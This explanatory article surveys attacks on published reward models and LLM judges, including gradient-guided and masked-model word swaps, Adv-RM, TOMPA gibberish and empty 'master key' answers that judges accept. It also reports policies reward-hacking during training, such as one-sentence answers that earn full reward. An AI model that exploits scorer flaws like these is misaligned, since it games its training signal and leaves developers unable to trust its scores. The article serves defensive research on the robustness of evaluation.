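# Attacks on published reward models, and what the history of spam filtering predicts

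## What are reward models, and what does publishing one give away?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores answers, usually ones written by a language model. Developers use these scores to train a language model, called the policy. They have the policy produce many answers, score them all with the reward model, and adjust the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. The best-known version of this procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward model stands in for human raters, who cannot read millions of answers.

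Reward models make mistakes, and training pushes a policy towards high scores whether or not its answers deserve them. When a policy gains reward through a flaw in the reward model, without doing the task better, researchers call it reward hacking. Several companies and institutes have put reward models online for anyone to download, so people with no part in the training can look for the same flaws. Outsiders have been looking for flaws in spam filters and antivirus programs for decades.

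### From pairs of answers to a score

A scalar reward model outputs one number for a prompt and an answer. Nobody supplies the right number. Annotators (people, or increasingly other models) look at two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and training then searches for scores that would explain their choices. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, use it in this form, where $r(x,A)$ is the score of answer $A$ to prompt $x$:

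$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,A)-r(x,B))}}$$

Training minimizes the average, over all the annotated pairs, of the loss

$$\log\left(1 + e^{\,r(x,\text{rejected}) - r(x,\text{chosen})}\right)$$

Suppose answer A scores 2.0 and answer B scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and $1/(1+e^{-1.5})$ is about 0.82, so these scores imply that annotators prefer A about 82% of the time. The loss on the pair is about 0.20 if the annotator chose A and about 1.70 if the annotator chose B. In the second case, the next training step lowers A's score and raises B's.

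The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score would change nothing, so a raw reward of 17 is meaningless until one knows what ordinary answers to that prompt score. The loss also constrains the model only on text that resembles its training pairs. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) traces reward hacking to this gap, because the annotated examples cover a small part of what a policy might write, and elsewhere the score can be almost anything.

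### What the policy maximizes

The standard RLHF objective, which Bukharin and colleagues also write out, has two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0\right)$$

The first term is the expected reward of the policy's answers $y$. The second is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model $\pi_0$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{KL}$, measures this drift as the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's probability under the policy and its probability under $\pi_0$. The constant $\beta$ controls the strength of the penalty.

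For a fixed prompt, the best possible policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by $e^{R/\beta}$ and rescales. Suppose the starting model writes the two answers above, whose scores differ by 1.5, equally often. With $\beta = 0.5$, the best possible policy writes the higher-scoring answer about twenty times as often as the other. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is over three million. An error in the score therefore has an exponential effect on how often the policy writes an answer, and the effect is larger when the penalty is weak (small $\beta$).

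Some developers leave the penalty out. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (Mehta and Chen, 2026) describes five training runs at the data company Surge AI, all without the penalty.

### Judges and verifiers

Much of the scoring in 2026 comes from judges, which are language models prompted or trained to grade answers in words. The chipmaker NVIDIA calls its judges generative reward models, or GenRMs, and they compare answers two at a time. In the procedure that *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes, the judge reads the conversation and both answers, reasons about their strengths and weaknesses, gives each a helpfulness score and then ranks them. DeepSeek-GRM, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, takes one answer at a time and, according to *ConsistRM* (2026), writes a critique and its own evaluation rules.

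Other judges work from a rubric, a list of requirements for one task. Mehta and Chen used OpenAI's closed model GPT-6.1 Sol this way. On two of their datasets the reward was $(c + 0.5a)/1.5$, where $c$ is the share of criteria that the answer meets and $a$ is 1 if it meets them all and 0 otherwise. An answer that meets nine of ten criteria earns 0.6, and one that meets all ten earns 1.0. On one of these datasets the judge was instructed not to count an answer's own claims to have met a criterion as evidence, presumably because a policy might make such claims to raise its reward.

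A verifier is a judge that compares an answer with a reference solution and decides whether they agree. NVIDIA used the open model gpt-oss-120b as a verifier to filter worked mathematics solutions, and kept the 545,431 that passed as training examples, according to its report *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). If the verifier wrongly accepts a solution, that solution becomes training data. For some tasks, an ordinary program can check answers without a learned scorer, for instance by running hidden tests on code.

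### Which scorers are public

Publishers of reward models compete on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that Malik and colleagues built at the Allen Institute for AI. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus (staying on the question) and ties. In the first five, the reward model scores four answers to each prompt, only one of which is good, so guessing gets 25%. The ties domain has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The model must score every correct answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one correct answer over another. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) uses 1,763 of the benchmark's cases, leaving out the ties.

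Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar model from the Chinese company Skywork, led the 2025 RewardBench 2 results with 84.1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a judge, got 79.5. It is impressive that an 8-billion-parameter model beat a frontier model of its day, but a high rank doesn't guarantee good RLHF results or resistance to attack. Malik and colleagues found that RLHF results can drop sharply when the reward model and the policy come from different model families, whatever the benchmark score. For the first RewardBench, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) even found a negative correlation, among top models, between benchmark score and the quality of the resulting policy. The wrong answers in RewardBench 2 also come from models that erred on their own or were told to err, and none came from a search for text that a particular reward model overrates. This is how the top-ranked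 model could also be one that Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) fooled with nonsense in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*.

Many other scorers are available. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) still compares itself with an older generation of scalar models (InternLM2, ArmoRM, Eurus, Starling, Tulu), and *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) with small judges such as RM-R1, JudgeLRM, FARE and RubricRM. Most of these appear mainly in research papers. There is less evidence that developers have trained released language models with public scorers. The clearest outside case is *Apertus* (2025), the report on a Swiss open model, whose makers aligned it with the leading Skywork model, which was trained on 26 million preference pairs. They scored a fixed set of answers instead of having the policy write new ones against the reward model, which leaves a policy little opportunity to find flaws. For the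 successor, *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes using the general-purpose open model Qwen3-235B as a judge to check rewritten safety answers for the fine-tuning data.

NVIDIA is the main example of a developer that releases the reward models it uses in training. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) each list a download for the GenRM that NVIDIA used in that model's RLHF.

| Published scorer | Kind | Publisher | Use |
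|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (several sizes) | Scalar | Skywork | Alignment of *Apertus* |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Scalar | NVIDIA | Attack targets for Bukharin and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Scalar | Allen Institute for AI | Released with the benchmark of Malik and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-GRM-16B | Judge | DeepSeek | Comparison model in *Beyond Length Scaling* |
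| Qwen3-Nemotron-235B-A22B-GenRM (two versions) | Judge | NVIDIA | RLHF of Nemotron 3 Nano and Super |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra GenRM | Judge | NVIDIA | RLHF of Nemotron 3 Ultra |

NVIDIA has published the reward model behind its own flagship, as the last row shows. It calls Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model, its "most capable model yet", and the June 2026 release includes the "GenRM used for RLHF". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not known to have done anything comparable.

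The judge shaped only part of Ultra, though. NVIDIA trained more than ten specialist models and then taught the final model to imitate them. The GenRM supplied the reward for the chat specialist, while software engineering, for example, used hidden tests. The judge's role in training Ultra was also over by the time of the release, so finding a flaw in it now can't affect that training run, but it matters to whoever trains with the same judge next.

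DeepSeek is in nearly the same position for a different reason. Its report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes dropping scalar reward models altogether. For tasks that rules cannot check, the policy itself acts as the judge, and training improves its answers and its judgments together. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, so anyone who downloads V4 probably has a model similar to the judge. It is not an exact copy, because specialist models did the judging and DeepSeek later distilled them into one.

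Most attack research targets scalar reward models, which are also the easiest to download, but DeepSeek and NVIDIA no longer rely on them for their newest models. That research therefore applies more directly to smaller developers than to frontier developers.

### What a download hands over

An attacker who has the weights has white-box access and can compute gradients. A gradient shows how the score would respond to a small change at each position in the text, so the attacker can pick out promising word swaps without trying them all. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) tested attacks including HotFlip, which works this way and cannot run without the weights.

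Second, publishing a reward model lets attackers query it privately, and therefore in large volume. Tamber and colleagues let their attacks score 256 candidate texts per step for up to 512 steps, or up to 131,072 scorings for a single piece of text. They found that smaller budgets could make models look misleadingly robust. That much scoring costs money on rented hardware, but on a company's server it would also be conspicuous.

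Score-only access, which lets someone submit text and see its score but not the model's weights, is less useful to an attacker but still enough for an attack. Zhang and colleagues used only this access to train an attacking language model on the returned scores, in batches of 512. The server's owner can notice the probing, cap the number of queries, cut off an account, and quickly change the model. Anyone who can pay for GPT-6.1 Sol can ask it to grade text, so Surge AI's judge can be probed this way, but OpenAI can monitor the queries.

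A published file allows none of that. It is a fixed copy. NVIDIA can put out a better judge, and did so between Nano and Super, but it cannot take the old one off other people's disks or make them upgrade. An attacker can work on the file for a year and know that the target has not moved. The copy also serves as a practice target for unpublished relatives, to the extent that attacks transfer from one model to another. (Defenders get the same file and the same freedom to experiment.)

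### Who is optimizing

Two quite different parties may push against a reward model, and publication matters to only one of them directly.

A policy in training receives the reward model's scores whether or not the weights are published. It can exploit the reward model without access to the weights or any intent to do so, because the training algorithm reinforces whatever scores well. Tamber and colleagues still describe the policy as an adversary, and NVIDIA's experience supports this view. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that larger and more capable policies exploited the reward model more, particularly when it was smaller than the policy. Judges that reason before grading helped, but "substantial failure cases" remained, so NVIDIA built the new judge on Ultra itself. Keeping that judge secret would not have helped with this problem. But publishing a reward model can spread its flaws to every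 developer who trains with it.

Being able to download a reward model helps outsiders, meaning people who want their own text, data or model to rate highly. They benefit only where the model scores their material, but this happens in more places than the name "reward model" suggests. Bukharin and colleagues list data selection and the moderation of live output among the uses, besides RLHF. To build its chat training data, NVIDIA used a GenRM to pick the best of several answers from another company's model, GLM-5. In search, Tamber and colleagues point to people who plant passages in a collection so that the ranking model shows readers advertising or misinformation.

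A developer can be an outsider too, when a judge grades the benchmark on which its model competes. Language models graded seven of the twelve headline benchmarks in Mehta and Chen's study. On two of the seven, about charts and documents, GPT-6.1 Sol graded the test with the same prompt it had used in training, and the scores rose by 11.2 and 13.8 points. Some of that gain could be skill at satisfying that grader. There is no sign that it is, and their tool-use model, which also trained under GPT-6.1 Sol, gained 12.7 points on a benchmark graded by a program. But because the same judge graded both training and testing, the two scores can't separate skill at satisfying the grader from improvement at the tasks.

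To an outsider, a reward model looks much like a spam filter. Both score text based on what they learned from examples people had sorted, and the sender gains by changing the score. Tamber and colleagues count an attack on a search or reward model as successful when bad text outscores text it should lose to, and that definition needs little change to fit junk mail. Sometimes one product can do both jobs. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* presents the company's small Content Safety model as a filter on live traffic, a judge, or a reward signal for training. A learned score can also let advertising through even when nobody is attacking it. While training Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA noticed that its quality classifiers were giving high scores to some translated web pages made up of small talk and ads, and an extra filtering pass before the data's release removed about 10.6% of the tokens.

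## How are published scalar reward models attacked?

Published reward models make many mistakes even when nobody is attacking them. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) built 1,203 pairs, each with a good answer and a flawed one of similar length and style. For the questions on law, policy and compliance, GPT-5-mini rewrote each good answer to introduce one fault, such as an invented authority or a missing caveat. Eight open scalar reward models scored the good answer higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of the test pairs. One of them, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, got only 21% of the pairs right when the fault was a missing caveat.

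All eight models scored the same flawed answers. An attacker instead adapts the text to one model by changing something, checking the score, keeping the change if the score rises, and repeating. This is difficult because there are far too many possible changes to try them all.

Trying every possible answer to find the highest-scoring one is still feasible when answers are one word long. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten published reward models to score answers to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?". It tested every token in each model's vocabulary (a token is a word, word fragment or symbol that the model reads as one unit), which is about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2. On one small Gemma-based model, "LOVE" scored highest, at 4.6. A guided search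 over three-token answers to the same question then found "LIFE" with a full stop and a piece of formatting markup, which scored 9.4. A vocabulary of 256,000 tokens gives about 17 quadrillion three-token answers, which is too many to try, and ordinary answers run to hundreds of tokens.

### Swapping one word at a time

HotFlip is a way of guessing which swap will help an attack most. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) developed it in *HotFlip* against a classifier of news stories. They changed one letter of the word "mood" in a story about Soweto, and the classifier's label changed from "World", at 57% confidence, to "Science and Technology", at 95%. One of the colleagues, Daniel Lowd, had been attacking spam filters since 2005.

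The method needs a score that responds smoothly to its input. In a scalar reward model, the network turns the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, $h$, and the score is a weighted sum of them, $r = w^\top h$. Calculus applies to everything in this chain except the text, because there is nothing halfway between two words. HotFlip gets around this by writing the text as numbers too. The token at position $i$ becomes a vector $x_i$ with one entry for each token in the vocabulary, 1 for the token that is there and 0 for all the others. Replacing token $a$ with token $b$ lowers one entry by 1 and raises another by 1. To first order, the score therefore changes by

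$$r(x_{i:\,a\to b}) - r(x) \;\approx\; \frac{\partial r}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial r}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}$$

A language model begins by looking up each token in a table of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for tokens. If $e_a$ and $e_b$ are the two embeddings and $g_i$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the embedding at position $i$, the chain rule turns the right-hand side into

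$$(e_b - e_a)\cdot g_i$$

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with $g_i = (0.5, -0.2)$, $e_a = (1, 0)$ and $e_b = (2, -1)$. Then $e_b - e_a = (1, -1)$, so the swap should raise the score by about $0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7$.

One forward and one backward pass through the model give $g_i$ for every position. A 300-token answer with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens has about 38 million possible single-token swaps. Scoring each swap directly would take a separate forward pass, but HotFlip estimates the effect of every swap on the score from those two passes.

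The estimates are rough because a derivative describes very small changes, while a swap replaces one embedding with another that may be far away. Attackers therefore use the estimates to shortlist edited texts, then run the reward model on those texts. Tamber and colleagues keep 16 versions of the text at a time, make 16 edited variants of each and carry the best 16 into the next step. Keeping several versions helps because the best single swap is not always part of the best combination.

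Tamber and colleagues tested this on 100 prompts from RewardBench 2, each with one good answer and three bad ones. They used only prompts on which every model in the comparison ranked the good answer first. The search then edited each bad answer until it outscored the good one or 512 steps had passed. Gradient-guided swaps succeeded 95.3% of the time against a 3-billion-parameter reward model that the researchers had trained.

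Gradients turned out to be dispensable. A search that made only crude edits (inserting, deleting and swapping characters, or duplicating, deleting and swapping words) succeeded 93.3% of the time. Another took its suggestions from ModernBERT, a masked language model, which is a model trained to fill in blanked-out words. ModernBERT proposed words that fitted the context, and the reward model's scores determined which ones to keep. This succeeded 99.3% of the time and took 48.6 edits on average, against 93.8 for the gradient-guided swaps. (A failed attack went into the records as 512 edits, so part of that gap comes from the gradient method failing more often.)

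The attack with less information did better, which is a little surprising. One likely reason is that the gradient estimate is least reliable for the unusual tokens it tends to produce, while a masked language model produces words that were common in the well-rated answers the reward model was trained on.

The same searches worked against the published Skywork-Reward-V2 models, though they usually needed more edits. The table gives attack success rates, with the average number of edits in brackets.

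| Reward model | Crude edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Masked-model swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for the study, 3B | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 1B | 86.0% (198) | 86.3% (230) | 95.0% (111) |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 3B | 57.3% (347) | 68.3% (308) | 89.7% (180) |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 84.0% (215) | 88.0% (166) | 93.7% (118) |

### Is the edited text still bad?

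These percentages count an attack as successful whenever the edited answer outscores the good one. Nobody checked whether the edits had improved the answer.

In the original word-level HotFlip attack, a swap that changed the meaning of a film review might also change its correct label. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore allowed only close substitutes, and could change the classifier's prediction for just 41 reviews, 2% of those it had classified correctly. Someone attacking a reward model doesn't need this restriction, because the answer starts out bad and can turn into any other bad answer. This makes the attack far easier, although the swaps can also improve the answer by accident.

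One example from Tamber and colleagues shows this happening. The prompt asks for a program that generates racial slurs, and the rejected answer gives eight steps for building one. The search left the first five steps alone and edited the rest. After 195 masked-model swaps, the answer outscored a polite refusal, but its ending now included a remark that generating racist content is illegal. The answer as a whole was still harmful and should have scored below the refusal, but some of its gain in score was probably deserved. The 99.3% may be somewhat inflated for this reason. The figures for gradient-guided swaps and crude edits may be less inflated, since those mostly produce nonsense.

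The success rate also depends on how long the attacker searches. On a search-engine model in the same study, crude edits succeeded 72% of the time with 8 versions, 8 variants of each and 128 steps, and 99.7% of the time with the full budget. Limited search probably explains why Bukharin and colleagues found word swapping weak. They tried 100 synonym substitutions per answer with an older tool, TextFooler, and human raters confirmed only 13% to 20% of the results as successful attacks.

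Simple tricks do poorly without a search. Tamber and colleagues also inserted unrelated sentences into good answers, sometimes at a fixed place and sometimes blended in by a language model. This raised the score in only 2.3% of cases on their own model and 2.0% on the 8B Skywork model, so these models generally mark down irrelevant material.

### When gradients fail

Gradient attacks do not always work. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested them on process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. The team used gradients to search for up to 100 extra tokens that would raise the scores of all eight flawed solutions in a set drawn from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

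The average score rose from 0.24 to 0.95 on Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter model. Adding the same tokens to eight flawed solutions to problems from the following year's competition raised the average from 0.31 to 0.92. On Skywork's 7-billion-parameter model, the best result was a rise from 0.29 to 0.35. On a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family, the score fell from 0.66 to 0.44.

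Tiwari and colleagues attribute the Qwen result to how they combined its step scores. They scored each solution by its lowest-scoring step, so raising one step's score doesn't help if another's drops. This explanation is plausible, but a search that finishes below its starting point is mostly evidence that the search failed. In the same study, a policy trained against the Qwen model soon earned a perfect reward by writing a single sentence that promised to solve the problem and then stopping. This was a serious flaw in the reward model, and gradient search was the wrong method for finding it.

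### Rewarding a model for disagreement

The policy that found that sentence was not meant to attack the reward model, but one can train a language model to do so with ordinary RLHF methods and without gradients from the target.

The main difficulty in training an attacker is defining success. An attacker rewarded only for the target's score may learn to write good answers. Bukharin and colleagues had this problem when they trained policies against a reward model for three times as long as was useful. The policies' answers scored well, but many were decent answers with a quirk or two, such as too much formatting. Human raters confirmed only 18% to 24% of the answers as successful attacks on the published models.

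Their own method, Adv-RM, brings in a second reward model as a stand-in for a human critic. The attacker looks for answers that the target, $R_1$, scores high and the second model, $R_2$, scores low:

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Both models' scores are standardized to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The threshold $T(x)$ is the average score that the target gives to an ordinary model's answers to prompt $x$. The constant $C$ is large enough that an answer below the threshold always earns less than one above it.

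With $\lambda = 10$ (one of the values tested), $C = 25$ and a threshold of 0, a good answer that scores 1.5 on the target and 1.0 on the second model gives the attacker a reward of $1.5 - 10 = -8.5$. A bad answer that scores 0.8 and −2.0 gives $0.8 + 20 = 20.8$, so training favours the bad answer even though the target scores it lower. For an answer that scores −1.0 and −3.0, the upper line of the formula would give 29, the highest reward of the three, and the attacker would learn to write bad answers that fool neither model. Because the target's score is below the threshold, the lower line applies instead and gives −26.

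An ablation, which removed one part of the method at a time, confirms that the threshold and the unequal weighting of the two models both matter. It used an artificial setting in which one reward model's scores served as the truth and the target was a second model trained to imitate them. The full method succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 0% without the threshold and 16% with equal weight on the two models.

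The real test targeted three published models that were near the top of the first RewardBench. The attacker started as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a much smaller model than any of the targets. Human raters and two language models compared its answers with ordinary ones. An attack succeeded if the target scored the attacker's answer higher than the ordinary one but the rater thought it was worse.

| Target | Human raters | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3 405B |
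|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The human figures are imprecise because they come from only four annotators and about 50 answers for each method. A true rate of about 94% could still produce 50 successes out of 50, and the true rate behind the 83% could easily be 73% or 93%.

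The 24% figure is the outlier. An attack counted as successful only if Llama preferred the ordinary answer in both orders of presentation, so it counted as a failure whenever Llama's preference changed with the order. Bukharin and colleagues also suspect that the attacks fooled the language-model raters along with the target. That fits the flaw they found in the 70B model, which gave high scores to long answers with gibberish in the middle, where a rater might miss it. (The next section covers how such raters fail.) It seems reasonable to trust the human ratings over Llama's, especially as DeepSeek-R1's were much closer to them, but the attack on the 70B model is less well established than the one on Skywork's.

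The other two models had different flaws. Skywork's gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, and the 340B model gave high scores to answers without punctuation. These flaws are simple enough that a person who knew about them could exploit them by hand. The attacks carried over only weakly, or not at all, from one model to another.

Adv-RM is most likely to miss flaws that many reward models share, perhaps because their training data overlap. The attacker is rewarded for text on which the two reward models disagree, and they don't disagree about text that both overrate.

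### Gibberish found from the score alone

Zhang and colleagues make the attacker write gibberish, so any high score is a mistake. They therefore don't need to define bad text or use a second reward model.

An ordinary language model is hard to train to write gibberish, because it has learned to write sentences and reinforcement learning can only reinforce things the model already sometimes does. TOMPA (Token Mapping Perturbation Attack) therefore scrambles the attacking model's output before it reaches the reward model. In one version, the attacker is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a fixed random permutation replaces each token it writes with another from the same vocabulary. Even if the attacker writes a fluent paragraph, the reward model receives a jumble. In the other version, the attacker is Qwen3-8B, and the Llama tokenizer decodes its token numbers. The same number stands for different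 text in the two vocabularies, so this also produces a jumble.

Training then goes as follows:

1. The attacker writes eight answers to a prompt from a collection of real chatbot conversations.
2. The fixed mapping scrambles each answer, and the reward model scores the scrambled text.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation.
4. It adjusts the attacker so that the answers with above-average scores become more likely.

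Because the third step compares answers only within their group, the attacker can learn even when all its answers score terribly. An answer at −16 in a group that averages −18 is reinforced as strongly as one at +44 in a group that averages +42, if both groups have the same spread. The attacker also isn't penalized for drifting away from the starting model ($\beta = 0$ in the RLHF objective).

The main target was the 8B Skywork-Reward-V2 model that led RewardBench 2. Before training, the permuted answers scored −18.15 on average, and about 1% of them outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. After training, they averaged +43.78, against +17.48 for GPT-5's answers, and all 800 test answers outscored GPT-5's. The version with mismatched vocabularies averaged +33.64 and outscored GPT-5's answers 97.6% of the time. One of the winning texts, which was supposed to be a five-sentence story about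 a girl and her dog, consisted of repeated programming terms mixed with punctuation and scraps of several languages.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 26.3 implies that annotators would choose the GPT-5 answer over the gibberish about four times in a trillion.

As a baseline, Zhang and colleagues also scored 2,048-token strings of random tokens. These averaged −3.42, and none beat GPT-5. So the reward model does not give high scores to all unfamiliar text, even though training does not constrain those scores. High-scoring gibberish is rare, and it took a search to find it. A developer who tests a reward model on random tokens would see low scores and wrongly conclude that nonsense never scores well.

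The result also holds on a second model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, where the two versions of the attack won 97.9% and 92.9% of the time and random strings won 1%. The margins were smaller there, at about +17 and +15 against +8 for GPT-5.

The high scores on the Llama-based model depend on the length of the answers. When Zhang and colleagues cut the mismatched-vocabulary answers short, every version of up to 1,792 tokens scored below the GPT-5 average. Between 1,792 and 2,048 tokens, the score jumped from about +7 to over +30. Capping answer length would defeat these texts but might not defeat the method, because the attacker was scored only on complete answers and was never rewarded for making shorter versions score well. Nobody has reported training the attacker under a tighter limit.

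Gibberish is not much use to an outsider who wants people to read the text. A spammer, for example, still has to sell something after the message gets through the filter. Word swapping works better for this because the attacker can leave the important part untouched and edit only the rest, as in the example with the eight steps. A policy in training doesn't have this constraint, because it is rewarded whether or not anyone could read the answer.

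### Rank, size and access

The 8B Skywork model could lead RewardBench 2 and still be fooled by all 800 permuted texts because the benchmark contains no answers written to fool it. A model can score much higher on such a benchmark without becoming harder to attack. Tamber and colleagues took pairs that the 8B model had ranked correctly, which a benchmark would count as passes, and their two word-swapping searches reversed the ranking in 88% and 94% of them.

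Size doesn't reliably predict robustness either, so finding out how robust a particular reward model is requires attacking it. In the same tests, the 3B Skywork model resisted attack better than both the 1B and 8B versions. Among the eight models that Liu and colleagues compared, the largest, with 20 billion parameters, did worse than a Skywork model with 3 billion. But the larger of the two Skywork process reward models resisted gradient-based attacks much better than the smaller one.

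Only the gradient methods need the model's weights. The masked-model search, Adv-RM and TOMPA work from its scores. Downloading a model lets an attacker score answers in bulk, which doesn't take much compute. Tamber and colleagues needed about 24 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip to run the gradient-guided search on 300 bad answers against one of their 3B models, or roughly five minutes per answer. Training an Adv-RM attacker took 12 hours on 16 older A100 chips.

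Adv-RM's attack on the Skywork model also required a second reward model that would disagree with it. Bukharin and colleagues used Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, which anyone can download. A published reward model can therefore help people attack a different one, even one whose owner has released only the scores.

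## How are language models that act as judges fooled?

A judge's yes-or-no verdict comes from a number, which the judge calculates in almost the same way as a scalar reward model calculates a score. Giving the verdict in words therefore doesn't necessarily make a judge harder to attack than a scalar reward model.

### The verdict as a gap between two scores

A verifier's prompt usually contains a question, the policy's answer and a reference answer, and it ends by asking for "YES" or "NO". To choose its next word, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The verdict depends on the gap between two of these logits:

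$$F = z_{\text{no}} - z_{\text{yes}}$$

The odds of NO against YES are $e^F$, so a gap of $F = 2$ makes NO about 7.4 times as likely as YES. In most of the tests below, the judge always writes its most likely token, which is NO when $F$ is above zero and YES when it is below. Text that moves the gap from 2 to −0.1 therefore raises the policy's reward from 0 to 1, even though YES is now only slightly more likely than NO.

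Each logit, like a scalar reward model's score, is a weighted sum of the network's numbers $h$. The gap is therefore roughly

$$F \approx (w_{\text{no}} - w_{\text{yes}})^\top h + b$$

where $b$ is a constant. A yes-or-no judge is in effect a scalar reward model that reports only the sign of its score.

The shortcut works only if the verdict is the first word the judge writes. Li, Wu and Liu (2025) checked this in *AdvJudge-Zero* on five open models with 1,000 prompts, and the first word was always YES or NO. Some other judges write an explanation first, so we learn little from the gap at their first word.

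Short, empty text can fool a judge because it contains no answer to compare with the reference. If the reference is 432, a judge can easily see that 216 doesn't match, but when the policy outputs only a colon, the judge has to recognize that the answer is missing.

Li and colleagues also recorded $h$ in three open models, with and without strings that had flipped a verdict, and found that 40% to 60% of the variation in the resulting shifts lay along a single direction. If the shifts were random, any one direction would account for less than 0.05%. Many different strings therefore seem to shift $h$ in much the same way. The average shift also favoured YES, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team examined only strings that had turned a NO into a YES.

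### Ten strings that contain no answer

The best-known demonstration, *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), began with a failed training run. The team was training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 30,000 questions, with the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as the judge. The smaller model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. When the team tested the trained model on 5,000 other questions, 94.26% of its answers consisted only of "Thought Process:", and the judge passed about 90% of the answers.

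The team then assembled ten strings of this kind, which they called master keys. Four were a space or a punctuation mark. The other six were words or phrases that might open a solution, including the word "Solution" in four languages. The team used each string as the complete answer to 18,252 questions from five benchmarks. Multi-subject RLVR and NaturalReasoning cover many subjects, while GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic), MATH (high-school problems) and AIME (competition problems) cover mathematics.

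None of the strings answers anything, so every YES is a false positive. The general-purpose judges even had instructions to output NO if a solution was unclear, incomplete or ambiguous. The table gives each judge's average false-positive rate and its highest rate for a single string on a single benchmark.

| Judge | Kind | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | Open, general-purpose | 80.6% | 95.1% |
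| Llama-3-8B | Open, general-purpose | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Open, general-purpose | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Open, general-purpose | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Omni-Judge | Open, specialized | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| General-Verifier | Open, specialized | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| Multi-sub RM | Open, specialized | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Closed | 12.4% | 57.7% |
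| o1 | Closed | 6.0% | 37.3% |

A judge's accuracy on real answers does not show how easily it can be fooled. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human graders on real answers almost as well as GPT-4o did (0.88 against 0.90 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement), but it accepted empty answers more than four times as often.

OpenAI and Anthropic have replaced the closed models in the table several times, so those models' rates are weak evidence about a judge like GPT-6.1 Sol. Gupta and Joshi's October 2026 survey of 58 studies, *Checking the Checkers*, still cited the GPT-4o and o1 figures. Li and colleagues tested newer open models, such as Qwen3 and Gemma 3, but those date from 2025. They left closed judges to future work.

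### Do judges solve the problem themselves?

Among the Qwen2.5 judges, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters had fairly low false-positive rates and agreed well with GPT-4o, but false-positive rates rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a large judge solves the problem itself, finds that its own solution matches the reference, and outputs YES without properly checking the policy's answer. They had noticed this behavior in Claude 4 Sonnet.

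To test the idea, they removed the question from the prompt, so the judge had nothing to solve. Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate then fell from 87.6% to 0.0% on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. The results for o1 also fit the idea. It accepted 17.6% of the empty answers on GSM8K but only 0.4% on AIME, where the problems are much harder.

Other results fit the self-solving explanation less well. Claude 4 Sonnet shows the opposite pattern, with 4.7% on GSM8K and 28.2% on AIME. Llama-3-70B accepted 89.1% on AIME, although models of its generation couldn't solve most of those problems. On NaturalReasoning, removing the question only lowered Qwen2.5-72B's rate from 62.3% to 50.1%. Self-solving probably contributes for some judges, but it can't be the whole explanation.

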